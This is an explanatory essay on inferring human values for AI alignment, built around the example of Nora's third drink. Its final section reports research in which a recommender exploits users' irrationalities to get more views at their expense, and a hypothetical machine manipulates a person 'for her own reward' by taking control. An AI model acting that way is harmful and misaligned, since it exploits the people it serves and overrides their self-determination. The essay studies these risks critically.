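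| Test | Effect of a random number on her offers | Effect of friends' drinking on Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Would she remove it? | Almost certainly | Perhaps on Tuesday, perhaps not on Friday |
| Does it appear across different goals? | Yes, for many kinds of goods | Only if she copies people in other things too |

Anchoring passes both tests. For Nora's drinking, the result of the first test depends on when she is asked. If she were offered a pill that would stop her friends' drinking from affecting her, she might take it on Tuesday but refuse it at ten on Friday, because joining in is part of the fun. The reader admitted that when a person's words and behaviour disagree, the behaviour may reflect their values rather than the words.

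The second test has a different weakness: it can show that an effect is general, but a general effect can still be a value, as a love of money is. Suppose Nora also orders dessert when her friends do and stays late at work when her colleagues stay. A single entry in her planner, "copies the people around her", would then take fewer bits than a separate taste for each situation. But a single entry in her reward function, "likes doing what others are doing", would apply just as widely and take about as many bits as the planner entry.

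Even the judgement that anchoring is irrational depends on what we think people care about. A commenter on *Normative assumptions* discussed money pumps, which are series of choices that cost someone money and return them to where they started. Theorists often use them to show that a pattern of choice is irrational. But the choices would be rational if the person enjoyed making them, and someone who loved being anchored could reasonably pay for the experience. The commenter said that ruling this out requires an account of the sort of things people care about, which the policy doesn't supply.

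For Nora, the shared assumptions also conflict. Armstrong says people count socially visible emotions as good grounds for a preference, which suggests that she wants the third drink. But *Humans interpreting humans* also says people agree that drunk people are less rational at carrying out long-term plans, and Nora has already had two drinks when she orders the third. A machine that extracted both assumptions perfectly would still have to decide between them. Armstrong expects such contradictions to be messy but manageable.

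A critic of *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that the programme only moves the problem. If Nora's behaviour doesn't determine her preferences, it doesn't determine the assumptions she uses to interpret other people either. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions was no easier than extracting the preferences, but he didn't think it was impossible. He also saw an advantage in extracting the assumptions, because one set could be used to interpret anybody, whereas Nora's values reveal little about anyone else's.

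### Looking inside the algorithm

The impossibility results concern behaviour, so knowing how a brain reaches its decisions could help identify a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrated this with two programs that model Alice, the poker player who might want either money or Bob.

One program estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold beats hers, so the first program estimates her chance at about 0.999. If the second program estimates it at 0.3 because Bob seems confident, both programs call, the first with the aim of winning and the second with the aim of losing.

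*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* sets out all four combinations of goal and belief.

| | Estimates from the cards (0.999) | Estimates from Bob's manner (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls if she is likely to win | Calls | Folds |
| Calls if she is likely to lose | Folds | Calls |

One could also watch Alice for longer or ask her what she wants. *Poker example*, which credits the idea to Xavier O'Rourke, suggests that this might not always be enough. Someone who wanted Bob might have played hard for money earlier in the evening so that Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. And people have strong reasons to lie about both poker and attraction.

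But reading the programs this way depends on the names of their variables, and a brain has no variable called "chance of winning". Suppose all we can see is a number that changes with Bob's confidence. It could be Alice's estimate of how likely he is to have good cards. If she thinks he is bluffing, it could be her estimate of how likely he is to have bad ones, and then a program that seemed to be playing to win is playing to lose. Armstrong suggested that the number is more likely to be an estimate of her chance of winning if it also rises when her own cards are better, or if it moves in the right direction whenever Bob shows his hand.

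His second example comes from Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to a card. Bob says "Aquatic", meaning "Dolphin", and Alice picks "New York". Her model of how Bob connects words is bad and gets worse every round. If we look only at that model, we could just as well say she is trying to lose. But if it is part of a larger model that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, it makes more sense to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

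*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* turns this into a general test. Within a given set of environments, a variable inside an agent stands for something in the world if knowing the variable lets us predict that thing well. For example, a thermostat's variable stands for room temperature under laboratory conditions. If someone leaves its thermometer in the sun, the variable still tracks the current in a wire but no longer the temperature of the room.

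By this test, a signal in Nora's brain that rises before a good Friday might represent company, alcohol or music, since they usually occur together. An evening with friends who have given up drinking would help separate them. One reader objected that the test assumes much of what needs explaining by starting with ready-made variables. People understand a cup by using it long before they have a word for it. There may also be no variable for a preference, if "what Nora wants" is a summary that observers make of many processes in her brain.

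*Anchoring vs taste* shows that we still need a normative assumption even when we know what every variable means. In its model, a simplified person will pay £1 or £3 for a bar of chocolate. In one scenario, the price depends on whether a wheel in a film clip stopped at £0.01 or £100. In the other, it depends on whether the clip showed nuts in the bar. The person contains a modeller, which picks out the relevant features and sends them to an assessor, which returns a price. In the first scenario, the modeller sends only the fact that the item is a bar of chocolate, but the assessor also receives information from the clip, and the wheel affects the price it returns. In the second, the modeller includes the nuts in what it sends.

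Armstrong then assumes that features the modeller doesn't pass on are irrelevant to the person's reward function. Under this assumption, anchoring is a bias and the response to nuts is a preference. But another agent could behave identically while passing on the number from the wheel and leaving out the nuts. For that agent, the same assumption makes anchoring a preference and the response to nuts a bias. Armstrong accepts this conclusion but says he wouldn't call such an agent human.

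In effect, the assumption is that people value only what they treat as relevant. This is plausible for prices, but it would be wrong about a diner who loves a restaurant for its soft lighting without ever having noticed the lighting. Under this assumption, Nora's third drink counts as a preference if she thinks about joining in when she orders, and as a bias if the sight of full glasses affects her without being one of her reasons.

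Researchers could at least investigate this question about her brain. The critic of *Figuring out what Alice wants* predicted that most neuroscientists would say their models and data are not yet good enough. The critic also pointed out that when a person imagines what someone else wants, their brain models the other person's judgements, and researchers would have to avoid counting those judgements as the person's own. Still, the critic was more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other.

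### Values without a fixed utility function

The methods so far look for preferences that Nora already has. Christiano's idealised deliberation instead treats a person's values as whatever they would conclude after thinking for a long time in good conditions. A mechanism description suits this approach because it can predict both what Nora will order on Friday and what she would say after a year of reflection. The machine could follow that answer without dividing her into a planner and a reward function.

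However, someone has to choose the conditions. Nora's values after her year of reflection might depend on whether it began with a letter from her doctor or a friend's wedding. The description would predict both outcomes without giving a reason to prefer one. The critic of *Figuring out what Alice wants* favoured a definition of this kind but called it a "pseudo-definition" that works only sometimes. For example, a person can't use it while doing the reflecting.

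The critic wanted reflection because current judgements may rest on bad information and incoherent philosophy, so a machine acting on them could act on errors. Armstrong shared this fear but also worried that reflection could discard too much. Even when a person's other values overrule a preference, he would keep it at a very low weight, because once a process starts throwing preferences away "there's no telling where that process might end up". *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes his procedure as sorting partial preferences into levels and combining them from the top down. The result is still a utility function, but the procedure constructs it rather than finding it in the person.

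In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether a utility function is the right thing to construct. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, using concepts that both describe and evaluate. Ranking Nora's evenings by a number leaves out why she ranks them that way. It also requires that she can compare any two evenings, although she may have no fixed rate for trading health for friendship.

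One proposed alternative is to keep several scores. Suppose a quiet dinner scores 8 for health and 4 for company, an evening at the bar scores 4 and 9, and drinking at home alone scores 2 and 1. Neither the dinner nor the bar is better than the other on both scores, but both are better than drinking alone. An assistant could advise Nora against drinking alone and let her choose between the other two. Somebody still has to decide which scores to keep, and a description of her mechanisms doesn't contain that list either.

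Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant rather than maximise a person's preferences, because those preferences change over time and vary with context. They think everyone with a stake in the standards should help negotiate them. A good assistant might book the table Nora asks for, remind her of a limit she has set if she has asked for reminders, and not try to steer her either way. It could do this without deciding whether her third drink is a mistake.

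This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Nora sets a limit on Tuesday and tells the assistant on Friday to forget it, the standards have to specify which instruction counts, and people could reasonably disagree about that. Doctors, bar owners and drinkers would probably want different rules. The paper is a broad review that aims to set a research agenda, and it presents none of its arguments as decisive.

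### Inferring values from other values

Another objection to utility functions is that they don't record why someone values a thing. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that we can often tell what people value without seeing them act on it. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from more basic things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

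He proposes that machines do the same. The value of an outcome, o, is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much they expect it to change the value they get from another outcome, xᵢ. Someone who gets a flu vaccination probably doesn't enjoy it but wants to avoid flu. A method that records only a reward for vaccination can't infer that the person also wants to avoid flu in other ways.

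Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nora values the taste of a third drink at 1. She values feeling part of the group at 10, and the drink raises the probability of that from 0.6 to 0.8, which adds 2. She values a ruined Saturday at −10, and the drink raises the probability of that from 0.1 to 0.5, which subtracts 4. The drink is worth 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 to her. But if she thinks it raises the probability of a ruined Saturday only to 0.2, she subtracts 1 instead of 4, gets a total of 2 and orders it.

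In this sense, the third drink could be a mistake, since Nora wants it only because of a false belief. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar example of someone who smokes because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health. He leaves open whether a machine should help with what the person wants or with what they would want if they knew the facts.

The method can derive the value of a vaccination from the value of health, but the most basic values have to come from other evidence. It also assumes that people's values fit together roughly as the formula requires, which is an assumption about the planner. If Nora's wish to keep up with her friends is a habit that serves no further goal, the formula will either treat it as a basic value or assign it a purpose it doesn't have.

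### Knowing the biases but not the values

Describing people as mechanisms can be dangerous unless someone adds their values to the description. Gorman and Armstrong argue that a machine that models people's values can achieve its goals by offering them something they want, while one that models only their irrationalities has nothing to offer and can only exploit them.

They illustrated this with a simulated video service. Each day the system picks one of 1,000 videos, and its goal is for the user to watch the video to the end. A video has five features that appeal to people's preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has a matching set of ten numbers. The probability that the user watches the whole video is

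exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones the user is susceptible to. Only the preferences matter to how much good the video does. Watching it is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, and doing something else is worth 0.

The results are averages over 150 simulated users.

| System | Videos watched to the end | Average reward for the user |
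|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and irrationalities, wants views | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Knows nothing at first, wants views | Below 40% at first, then rising | Negative, moving towards −2.4 |
| Knows both, picks what the user would prefer | About 46% | About +3 |

Two other systems each began with half of the information, one about users' preferences and the other about their irrationalities. They were equally successful at getting people to watch, but the first did its users less harm and the second did more. The difference shrank over time as the first system learned what else made people watch and chose videos that suited them less well, while the second gradually added videos they liked.

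The negative rewards depend on the numbers Gorman and Armstrong chose. A 77% chance of watching corresponds to Δ_R² + Δ_p² of about 0.26, or roughly 0.13 for each part, and a video harms the user whenever Δ_R² is above 0.1. If watching were worth 10 − 50Δ_R², the same videos would on average do some good. The comparison between the two half-informed systems depends less on these numbers, because users watch both systems' videos equally often and one system starts with better-matched videos.

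An objector could also say that the harm comes from the system's goal rather than its knowledge. The system that does users the most good has complete information about their irrationalities. The one that starts with no information learns to exploit people from what they watch, without anyone telling it what an irrationality is. Similarly, a bar's marketing app wouldn't need information on whether Nora's third drink is a mistake. If its mechanism description predicted that a message from a friend at half past nine brings her out, the app could prompt a friend to send one every Friday.

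Gorman and Armstrong reply that a system's goals are often wrong while people are still developing it, so what it knows in the meantime matters. They therefore recommend learning values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. This conflicts with methods that learn the planner first, including one that Shah and his colleagues tested. The recommendation may also be hard to put into practice, since anyone who learns what Nora values will be able to predict much of what she does.

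Even a system with the right values could be dangerous. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that knows a person's true reward function and tries to maximise it. If the person isn't fully rational, their own policy produces less reward than acting optimally would, so the machine can increase the reward by taking control. If Nora does value her health and her evenings out are a mistake, the machine could increase her reward by manipulating her into staying at home. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination, so any value Nora places on running her own life would have to be added to it.
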